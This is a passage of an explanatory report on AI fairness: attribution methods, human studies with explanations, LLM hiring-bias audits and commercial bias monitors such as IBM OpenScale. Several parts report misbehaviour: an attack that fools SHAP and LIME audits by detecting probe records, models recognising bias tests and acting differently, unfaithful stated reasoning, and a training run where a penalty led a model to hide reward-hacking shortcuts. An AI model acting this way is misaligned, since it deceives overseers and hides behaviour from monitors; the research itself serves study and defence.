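Postcode and missed payments widen the gap in approval rates, and time in the current job narrows it. In the model that uses only postcode, postcode would account for the entire 40-point gap.

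Other measures, such as a gap in error rates, need a different calculation. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes replacing the model's output in Shapley's formula with the fairness measure. *v(S)* is then the gap when the model has only the inputs in *S*, and an input's attribution is the average change in the gap when that input is added to sets of the other inputs. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add a statistical test of each input's contribution. In census data on income, they found that age, working hours and marital status produced the unfairness between men and women.

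This method solves the postcode problem, but only after someone has measured the gap. To do that, the lender must know or infer each applicant's group and choose a measure of fairness. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* states that its method explains whichever measure the user has chosen and does not help with the choice. The developer can then use attribution to decide which inputs to examine.

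Dividing a gap among inputs may also lead the developer to the wrong remedy, because, as *On Explaining Unfairness* warns, it ignores causal links between them. If employers underpay members of group B, who then move to cheaper areas, a gap that began with pay may be attributed to postcode. Dropping postcode may then do little to reduce the gap, since income can stand in for it. Like ordinary attributions, the numbers also do not establish whether using an input is justified.

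*FairSHAP* (2025) adjusts training data without a human reviewer. It uses attributions to find the values that contribute most to unfairness, matches people across groups, and changes those values before training. In its experiments, this reduced the gap in selection rates. Attributions can therefore help reduce bias, but the experiments do not show that a person could do the same by reading the attributions.

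### What researchers claim for explanations

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. The broadest is that explanations make AI fair in a general sense. Five others are that explanations help people report bias, trace its sources, reduce it, judge whether a system is fair, or adjust a system to their own idea of fairness. The last is that explanations make people feel a system is fair.

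The survey finds three common faults. Many claims are vague about which explanation method helps whom, and with what kind of fairness. Many assume that any use of a protected trait is unfair without saying why. Others rely on the tools for things they cannot do, such as proving equal selection rates from a low attribution. Deck and colleagues analysed arguments rather than pooling experimental results, so the survey is better evidence that researchers have overclaimed than that explanations never help.

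They also object to making people feel more fairly treated as a goal in itself. A better goal would be for people to consider a system fair only when it is. In research they cite, people judged a system's fairness mainly by whether the result favoured them, and explanations could raise trust even when researchers had told participants the system was unfair.

The organisation under suspicion often supplies the explanation, so it has an incentive to choose one that reveals little, and it can also cheat. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe an attack that exploits how SHAP and LIME query a model with artificial records. A dishonest lender adds a detector that recognises these records and sends them to a harmless model, while real applicants go to the biased one. The explanations then describe the harmless model, which isn't used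 on real applicants. Researchers tested this attack on income and rearrest data, and it worked against both tools with little loss of accuracy.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no explanation method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model is fair. Their proof uses a model that behaves like an unfair model on real applicants and like a fair one on every record an auditor tries. This is a good reason to reject explanations as proof of fairness, but the argument depends on the auditor's records differing from real applications. An auditor who had a lender's actual decisions and knew applicants' groups could still find a gap in approval rates.

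### Worse explanations for some groups

Explanations may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured fidelity on four datasets. Fidelity differed by up to 7 percent between subgroups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 percent below the overall average. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) cites similar gaps by gender and race, and focuses on LIME because of its wide use on tabular data.

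An overall fidelity figure can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a simple stand-in model agrees with the lender's model for 96 percent of 900 applicants from group A and 76 percent of 100 from group B. Its overall fidelity is 94 percent, but it misrepresents the lender's model for almost a quarter of group B. A reviewer who relied on it would be less able to spot mistakes about group B than about group A.

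*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes averaging several measures of explanation quality within each group and testing whether the averages differ. The measures include fidelity and stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations). The paper does not treat every difference as harmful, since one group's explanations may simply involve fewer inputs. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) applies the idea to text, using pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the reasons that language models state for their decisions may also vary in quality between groups.

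Popoola and Sheppard offer a general definition of a fair explanation. If *E* is the explanation, *R* the inputs relevant to the task and *G* the person's group, then for every value *r*

P(*E* | *R* = *r*, *G* = A) = P(*E* | *R* = *r*, *G* = B).

People who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same range of explanations, whatever their group. For example, suppose two loan applicants differ only in group. The lender approves both, so comparing approval rates would not reveal that its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income.

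The definition depends on which inputs count as relevant, and Popoola and Sheppard exclude proxies for the protected trait. If postcode is relevant, the postcode model passes, because neighbours get the same explanation whatever their group. If postcode is a proxy, no relevant inputs remain, so the test compares everyone in group A with everyone in group B. The model then fails, because postcode counts in favour of 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The formula doesn't specify whether postcode is relevant, so a forum would have to decide whether a lender may use it at all.

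From this definition and earlier measures, Popoola and Sheppard derive five requirements. Four concern the explanations and how hard they are to act on. For example, advice to earn $15,000 more may be technically correct for everyone but much harder for one group to follow. The fifth is that all groups should be equally able to understand, contest and use an explanation. The survey found no measure of this, and testing it would require studies with people.

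### Telling professors from teachers

Even an accurate explanation helps only if the reviewer can use it to tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this with 600 lay people. Each participant read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for every correct answer. A model recommended an answer for each biography. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six errors followed gender stereotypes: the model mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

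Schoeffer and colleagues randomly divided participants into three groups. One group saw only the recommendations. The second also saw highlights on job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third saw highlights on words that predict gender, some obvious, such as "husband", and some less so, such as "engineering". LIME generated the highlights from two real models, one trained on each vocabulary. They chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so every group saw the same recommendations with the same biased errors.

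| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider than 19.3 | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57 percent of the time, so participants gained little from thinking about the explanations.

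Accurate explanations that named only job-related words made people rate the model as much fairer, although its recommendations were just as stereotyped. People who saw these explanations were also less likely to overrule the model when it wrongly classified a man as a professor, and the gaps in error rates between men and women widened.

Gendered highlights made people suspicious of the model. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants who saw them overruled the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. They were more likely to reject "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was a teacher. Fewer women professors and more men professors were labelled as teachers, which halved the gap between the two groups but didn't make the decisions more accurate. Participants who thought the model least fair overruled 52 percent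 of its recommendations, compared with 31 percent for those who thought it fairest, but the first group was no better at choosing which to overrule.

Whether the narrower gap is an improvement depends on the aim. An organisation that wants only equal error rates might welcome it. If the aim is to correct mistakes about individuals, the explanations failed, because participants spread the errors more evenly without removing them.

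The experiment is limited because the participants were not recruiters, the researchers left out biographies that were too easy to classify, and each participant saw only one kind of highlight, whereas a real model might use both. But inaccurate explanations did not cause the result, since Schoeffer and colleagues used simple models that LIME could describe faithfully. The result also fits other research on AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI only when it is right, and in many studies have made them worse at this, although people given explanations have sometimes outperformed both unaided people and the AI.

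### Parole decisions with a warning about bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The explanation was a chart of the AI's overall bias between ethnic groups, with bars showing how much each input contributed, so reviewers did not have to infer bias from a list of inputs.

The 48 participants were lay people from the United States, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history across both races and sexes to remove existing differences between groups. Every participant made decisions unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the chart, in an order that varied between participants.

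A false positive here means refusing parole to someone who did not reoffend. For each participant, Daish and colleagues took the absolute difference between the false positive rates for Black and white candidates, then averaged these differences across participants. They did the same for men and women.

| | Unaided | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
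| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Racial gap in false positives | 39.6 points | 19.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Gap between the sexes in false positives | 29.2 points | 22.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The racial gap fell by more than half while accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the drop came with the advice, and the chart was associated with a further drop of only 2.8 points. The chart also made the system harder to use, and participants wrongly answered 40 percent of questions about the direction of the bias.

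The number of decisions could explain most of this result. With eight decisions, each race's false positive rate depends on only two candidates who did not reoffend. Suppose someone without any racial bias decides by tossing a coin. The two rates will be equal with probability 6/16, differ by 50 points with probability 8/16, and differ by 100 points with probability 2/16. The average gap is therefore

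(8/16 × 50) + (2/16 × 100) = 37.5 points.

The average gap falls to 27.3 points with 16 decisions, when each rate depends on four candidates, and to 19.6 points with 32, when each depends on eight. The coin-tosser therefore appears much fairer just by making more decisions. Participants were not tossing coins, but the average gap would shrink similarly for an unbiased person who wrongly refuses 30 percent of candidates, from about 33 points with 8 decisions to 25 with 16 and 18 with 32.

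*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of disparity between groups are too high on average, because they ignore the direction of chance differences and so keep them from cancelling out. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) adds that small samples make the overestimate larger. For one such measure, the variance between groups, it gives a correction that subtracts the variance expected from sampling error. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) finds that small samples also distort the error rates and predictive values on which many fairness measures depend.

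Daish and colleagues checked the effect of the unequal numbers of decisions before the study by running a simulation with synthetic data. They found that the variability their design introduced was not statistically significant, but they describe this check in one sentence and give no figures, so it does little to address the problem calculated above. Their significance tests do not establish that bias fell either, because a fall in chance variation can also produce a significant difference.

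Other results suggest chance played a large part. The chart concerned ethnic bias, and nobody told participants that the AI might discriminate by sex. Yet when the chart appeared, the gap between the sexes fell by 10 points, more than the racial gap did. Daish and colleagues treat this as a benefit of the explanations, but one would expect the same result from doubling the number of decisions.

They also report that the chart made parole refusals more accurate. The average share of refused candidates who did reoffend (the predictive value of a refusal) rose from 45 percent unaided to 63 percent with the chart. The unaided figure is surprisingly low. Half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who is right more than half the time must have a predictive value above 50 percent, and participants' average accuracy was 60 percent. The low figure may result from averaging participants' individual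 values, each based on only a few refusals.

Another limitation is that Daish and colleagues simulated both the advice and the explanations. The advice was right half the time for every group, and a random number generator produced the bias shown in the charts. This let the researchers control what participants saw, but it meant there was no real bias to find and nothing useful to learn from the charts. At most, the study could show that warnings about bias change how people decide.

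Daish and colleagues sensibly used absolute gaps, since participants' opposite biases would otherwise cancel out. They could keep that measure and remove the distortion by drawing eight decisions, balanced in the same way, from each of the longer conditions and recalculating the gaps. To test whether a chart helps people correct bias, a new study would also need a biased model and charts that describe it accurately. Researchers could then check whether reviewers overrule the model more often when it is wrong.

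## Decisions made or advised by language models

Some employers and recruitment platforms now screen applications with large language models, which developers train to predict text and then adapt to follow instructions. The employer gives the model a CV, a job description and an instruction such as "answer yes or no". Unlike the lender's model in the earlier examples, a language model has no fixed list of inputs. A name, a pronoun, a college or membership of a professional society can reveal an applicant's sex or ethnicity, so deleting one field does not remove the information.

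A language model can also write reasons for its answer in plain English, which no attribution method does. But wording that has nothing to do with the applicant may change the answer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a model's acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the same request.

### Testing a stated reason

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what caused the output. An unfaithful reason can still be true and sensible. For example, a model may reject a job applicant and give the reason "no experience with cloud software". This may describe the applicant correctly and be a fair ground for rejection, yet the model might have accepted the same CV under a different name.

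The standard test adapts a method that economists use on human employers:

1. Make two copies of a CV that differ only in a group signal, usually the name.
2. Ask the model for a decision and its reasons on each copy.
3. Count the pairs in which the decisions differ, and in which direction.
4. In those pairs, check whether the reasons mention the signal.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of applicants, without asking for reasons. It cites the class action against the screening vendor Workday as a reason for such tests. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with a white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with a Black-sounding name in 443, so the gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The gap alone understates how many applicants might have got a different answer under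 another name, because the answers differed in 1,396 pairs.

For the fourth step, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) classifies the written reasoning by whether it cites the signal as a factor, mentions it but dismisses it, or leaves it out. If the signal changed the answer, only reasoning that cites it as a factor is faithful. One changed answer is weak evidence that the signal was responsible, because a model can give different answers to the same request. A consistent gap over many CVs is much stronger evidence.

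Miles Turpin and colleagues made the problem of unfaithful reasoning widely known in 2023. In one of their tests, they arranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always option A. Models then tended to choose A on new questions and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that most later tests also plant a known cue. Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give an argument for each answer.

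### Gaps that appear in realistic conditions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) is the most informative study of decisions about people. It tested three commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four models whose internal workings anyone can inspect (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). The models decided whether to interview applicants for IT jobs, based on real CVs to which the researchers had added names and pronouns.

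Every request included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences for either favouring or penalising historically disadvantaged groups. When the request was simple, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite the instructions against bias, and for some combinations of model, context and instruction, the gap reached 15 points. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

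Adding text from Meta's careers page widened Mistral's racial gap in acceptance rates from 2 to 11 percentage points. Mistral accepted about 40 percent of candidates in the realistic setting, so an 11-point gap corresponds to rates of roughly 34 percent for white candidates and 45 percent for the comparison group. The adverse impact ratio would be about 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

It was hard to predict which details would produce a gap. The three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included text from Meta's careers page and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The gaps disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked for brief reasoning before the answer, but came back when they added the top-10-percent rule. They suspected that the page's language about diversity was causing the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it.

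Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

Where the gaps between groups were statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 CVs changed when the signal of race or gender changed, and again they found no acknowledgement of this in the reasoning.

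In one published example, the same CV appears under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. In its reasoning for Williams, the model treats a military background as transferable and recommends an interview. In its reasoning for Baker, it cites the military background and a dated CV format as grounds for rejection. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias, since both describe the CV fairly accurately. The bias is in how much weight the model gives the same facts, which a reader can see only by comparing the two explanations.

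### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier research had found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving along it makes the concept more or less present. The method has four steps, which they applied to race and gender separately:

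1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a CV, move every activation *v* to that midpoint along *u*:

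*v′* = *v* − (*v · u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the average is 3 for white candidates and −1 for Black candidates, so *b* is 1. An activation at 2.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at −0.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end at 1, and everything at right angles to *u* stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, typically to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. This was a demanding test of the edit's robustness, because Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from invented scenarios but measured the gaps using real CVs, two companies' careers pages and a selective hiring rule. The edit also reduced the gaps in the college test, although the directions came from names and explicit statements of race. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige.

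They checked for side effects with MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and by comparing how many candidates each model accepted:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before, realistic setting | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
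| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That is plausible for Mistral, whose acceptance rate fell to about the earlier rate for white candidates, but it cannot fully explain the change in the smaller Gemma-3. Even a 12-point gap would have put that model's two groups at about 48 and 60 percent before the edit, and afterwards both were near 67 percent, so the edit made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer would have to check the quality of the candidates the model accepted as well as the gap between groups. The study did not measure which candidates would have done the job well.

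Editing a model's activations requires access to them, so an employer that rents a commercial model would depend on the vendor to make the edits. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of its scenarios lacked a detailed job description.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the edit. The closest earlier attempt, by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, removed information about race from two smaller models. It cut bias by about half but transferred poorly to requests with different wording. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness* is therefore good evidence that the approach can work where instructions fail, but an employer could not assume it would work on another model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applies a related technique to credit. It adds a demographic direction to a model's activations and counts how many loan decisions change. This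 could reveal that decisions depend on demographic group even when approval rates are equal.

### Do newer models show the same gaps?

Most audits from 2026 find smaller gaps. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-3.5 favoured white-sounding names, but every model from 2024 onwards either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

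In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests, including a difference in hiring of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale in favor of Black-sounding names. To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They reliably detected the large gaps but not the smallest. In lending, they could not rule out a small penalty in the rankings.

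Neither audit contradicts Karvonen and Marks, because neither recreated the conditions in which Karvonen and Marks found gaps. Gao and colleagues named real firms and jobs, but both teams used short requests that didn't describe company culture or demand the top 10 percent. Newer models may no longer have the problem, or they may pass only the simple version of the test, as the older ones did.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They gave equal ranks just as consistently when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show whether the models treat races differently. The researchers therefore disguised the comparison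 by mixing stronger and weaker applications, and the models then gave that description only 2 percent of the time. In these disguised rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any difference in race.

Random variation in scores can also look like bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave each application six names and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In their first draft, they reported a substantial disparity because this gap was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs. But even if names have no effect, the range of six scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. After correcting the error, they found only small effects in hiring, with names suggesting white men scoring lowest.

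The gaps extend beyond race and gender, and some disfavour disadvantaged groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's group outright. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. A comparison of ten models before and after that training showed that it increased all three effects. It also changed activations in the models' deeper layers in ways that raised the odds for women and Black candidates and lowered them for disabled candidates. This supports the idea that developers can find an internal representation of the bias. It also means that an edit aimed at race and gender might leave a penalty for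 disability in place.

A model could slightly favour women when an employer asks whom to interview, and men when the employer asks what to pay. Keita and colleagues had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1 to 3 percent. Much of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions had the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one told to act as a senior expert.

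*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes research with 14.8 million requests in which conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias depended on how the same group was signaled. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender.

Asking a model to reason first does not reliably reduce bias. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compares answers to the same pairs of applications with and without reasoning. Reasoning removed some differences within pairs but created more than it removed. This is consistent with Karvonen and Marks's tests, where the gaps vanished with reasoning and then returned.

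There is little comparable evidence on public benefits. The nearest case is a charitable-aid benchmark in which models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this finding. The reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or triage, and when they reran the original aid requests, the results were in the same direction but too uncertain to confirm it.

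### When the model only advises

Many employers would use a language model to advise a recruiter rather than to decide alone, so its influence may lie in how it describes candidates. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries by four models. Changing the candidate's name barely affected the facts in a summary, but it sometimes changed the evaluative language, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so an audit that compared average selection rates could miss the effect.

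Recruiters may not correct biased AI advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice that favoured some racial groups. They followed the advice up to 90 percent of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

### Penalising what a model writes

If a model's reasoning mentioned race, a developer might be tempted to train the model not to mention it. An accident at Google suggests why this is risky. Training rewards a model for good answers, and the model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

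Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a run with a penalty on reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer shortcuts.

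The run was small, was not part of any released model and did not concern decisions about people. Applying its result to hiring is an inference, but the mechanism is general, since a model can avoid a penalty on what it writes by writing something else. If a vendor penalised references to race, the model's reasons might look fairer without its decisions becoming fairer. Customers would also no longer see the bias in cases where the model would otherwise have disclosed it.

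A stated reason that mentions race is worth investigating for a court or regulator, but the omission of race is almost no evidence that race played no part. The employer can test the reason it gives. If that reason is a lack of cloud experience, the employer can add the experience to the applicant's CV and run the model on it several times, then restore the original CV, change only the name, and repeat the runs. If changing the name alters the decision more often than adding the experience does, the employer should not tell the applicant that the rejection was for lack of cloud experience.

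## What commercial bias-detection and explanation services offer

A lender or employer that doesn't want to write its own tests can buy software that runs them. On 19 September 2018, IBM announced an early service of this kind for models already in use. IBM (2018) promised that the service would explain decisions and detect bias as the model made decisions, and recommend extra data to help correct the bias. It would also record the model's accuracy, fairness and lineage, meaning where the model came from and how it had changed. The service would work with models built on rival platforms, and its charts would make businesses less dependent on AI specialists. In the same announcement, IBM reported a survey of 5,000 executives in which 60 percent feared liability and 63 percent lacked the skills to manage AI.

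IBM later sold the service as Watson OpenScale. Howard and Howard (2019) wrote in *IBM Watson OpenScale* that they knew of no other product that could correct bias while a model was running. Their brief, which IBM hosts on its website, describes the product's features but reports no test of how well they work.

### How the monitoring works

OpenScale copies the data that a model scores into a database, a step called payload logging, and bases its later calculations on this log. The log covers only the model, not the whole decision system. If a fixed rule rejects an applicant before the model scores her application, or a loan officer overrules the model's estimate, OpenScale will not detect this unless the lender also records those decisions.

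The customer then chooses which fields to check and divides each into a monitored group, which may be at risk of bias, and a reference group. IBM's examples are women and non-binary people compared with men, and people aged 18 to 25 compared with everyone older. At first, customers had to pick the fields themselves. IBM's *Making Monitoring AI Bias a Little Easier* announced that the software would look for sex, ethnicity, marital status and age in a model's data and recommend monitoring them. This helps customers who might forget to monitor one of these fields, but it doesn't help a US lender that has no data on ethnicity because the law stops it from asking.

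The customer must also specify the favourable outcome. This is easy to get wrong, because a credit model usually predicts default, and the applicant wants the opposite prediction. DataRobot, which sells a similar monitor, warns customers about this mistake. Suppose a lender approves 65 percent of group A and 55 percent of group B, and so refuses 35 percent of A and 45 percent of B. If someone enters "will default" as the favourable outcome, the software divides 45 by 35 and reports that group B is doing 29 percent better than group A.

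With the right setting, the basic fairness score is the adverse impact ratio written as a percentage. IBM's *Disparate impact in Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* gives the example of a model that rates 80 percent of the monitored group and 100 percent of the reference group as "no risk", for a score of 80 percent. The monitor raises an alert when the score falls below a threshold set by the customer. A score above 100 percent, which means the model favours the monitored group, does not trigger an alert under this rule. However, IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale* describes the threshold as an acceptable *difference* between the two percentages. For the lender above, the ratio is 85 percent and the difference is 10 points, so a customer needs to know which measure the alert uses.

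According to IBM's *Calculating fairness*, the monitor runs every hour on the most recent records, and the customer decides how many. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of applicants in each of two equally large groups. With 100 records, chance alone will push the score below 80 percent about one time in 12, or twice a day if every hour brings 100 new applicants. With 1,000 records this almost never happens, but the score responds slowly to a real change. If the lender gets 100 applications a day and the monitored group's approval rate suddenly drops to 42 percent, the score will take about a week to fall below 80 percent.

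### Flipping the group

OpenScale also tests how the model responds to the group itself. It copies each woman's record, changes "female" to "male", leaves everything else the same and runs the model again. It then does the reverse for men. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply:

| | Approved when recorded as female | Approved when recorded as male |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 women | 50 | 60 |
| The 100 men | 60 | 70 |
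| All 200 people | 55% | 65% |

IBM calls the 65 percent "perfect equality" because it is the approval rate the model would give if it treated everyone as a man. Comparing the two columns gives a score of 55/65, or 85 percent. Comparing the women's actual approval rate with the men's gives 50/70, or 71 percent. If the threshold is 80 percent, only the second comparison would trigger an alert.

The two scores differ because the men in this example also have stronger files. Flipping the group removes that difference and isolates the effect of recorded sex. This can reveal disparate treatment, but it is a poor test for disparate impact. If the model does not use sex, flipping it changes nothing, and the score from flipped records is 100 percent however large the gap in approvals. The postcode-only model discussed earlier would score 100 percent despite an adverse impact ratio of 0.5.

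IBM's software partly addresses this problem. A customer can add a field that the model does not use, such as age, and the software looks for associated values among the model's inputs. IBM's example is the profession "student", which may imply that someone is young. The customer still has to know the applicants' ages to set this up.

### Corrected outputs and single explanations

When the monitor finds bias, it can also suggest a different output. IBM's *Reviewing debiased transactions* describes two versions. In "passive debiasing", the software reviews the past hour's records, trains a second model to predict where the first will be biased, and calculates corrected outputs. In "active debiasing", the lender's software requests a corrected output each time someone applies. If the service detects that the model is treating the applicant in a biased way, it changes the applicant's group in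 the record and returns the model's output for the changed record. For example, if the model would refuse a woman but approve her if she were recorded as a man, the service returns an approval.

IBM's active debiasing replaces the model's output and leaves the model unchanged, although IBM describes it as "changing the model in real time". It also uses the applicant's protected trait when the decision is made, so in US lending it is open to the same legal objection as group-specific cut-offs. A lender that used it would also have to take care with explanations, because the reasons for the original output do not explain a decision based on the replacement. IBM turns debiasing off by default for new deployments.

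For a lasting correction, the software lists the biased records in a table, and the customer must label them by hand and retrain the model. For a loan model, the right label is not obvious, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The 2018 announcement described the service as "fully automated", which is fair for the alerts but not for the labeling and retraining.

For a single decision, OpenScale shows the factors involved, how much each contributed and how different values might have changed the outcome. These attributions and counterfactuals have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. OpenScale also reports a confidence level, which applies to the model's prediction and not to whether the explanation is right.

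Other vendors leave similar choices to the customer. DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring* has customers select the protected features, the favourable outcome, the threshold and the measure of fairness. DataRobot warns that scores based on different measures or data are not comparable. Databricks' *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models* suggests sending alerts to an on-call person or team, which the customer must appoint. The customer also has to supply the eventual outcomes to measure accuracy or error rates, and a lender may wait a year for those.

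### Three toolkits

Alongside the 2018 service, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free library for measuring and reducing bias. It includes reweighting and the training method in which an adversary guesses the applicant's group. IBM contrasted it with earlier free tools that only checked training data. AI Explainability 360 followed in 2019. MacSurfer's *IBM offers explainable AI toolkit, but it’s open to interpretation* describes it as a Python library of eight algorithms. Some of these build simple rule-based models instead of explaining complicated ones. The third package, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, provides tools for attacking models with altered inputs or corrupted training data, and for defending them.

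The division into three packages matches how IBM's researchers described the problem. In a 2018 blog post that VentureBeat quoted, Aleksandra Mojsilovic, then head of AI foundations at IBM Research, listed bias, lack of explainability and adversarial attacks as separate vulnerabilities. The three tasks also require different data or access. Measuring bias requires records of decisions about many people whose groups are known, while explaining a refusal requires the model and one applicant's record. Testing a model against attacks requires enough access to feed it altered inputs repeatedly.

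Separate packages are convenient for developers, but the properties they test affect each other. A bank could reduce a gap between groups with the first toolkit, explain refusals with the second and test its model against attacks with the third, without ever checking whether the bias correction had made decisions easier to flip or changed the reasons given in its refusal letters. The robustness toolkit concentrates on hostile inputs, so a lender would need other tests to find out how a recession would affect its model.

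### Which services remain in late 2026

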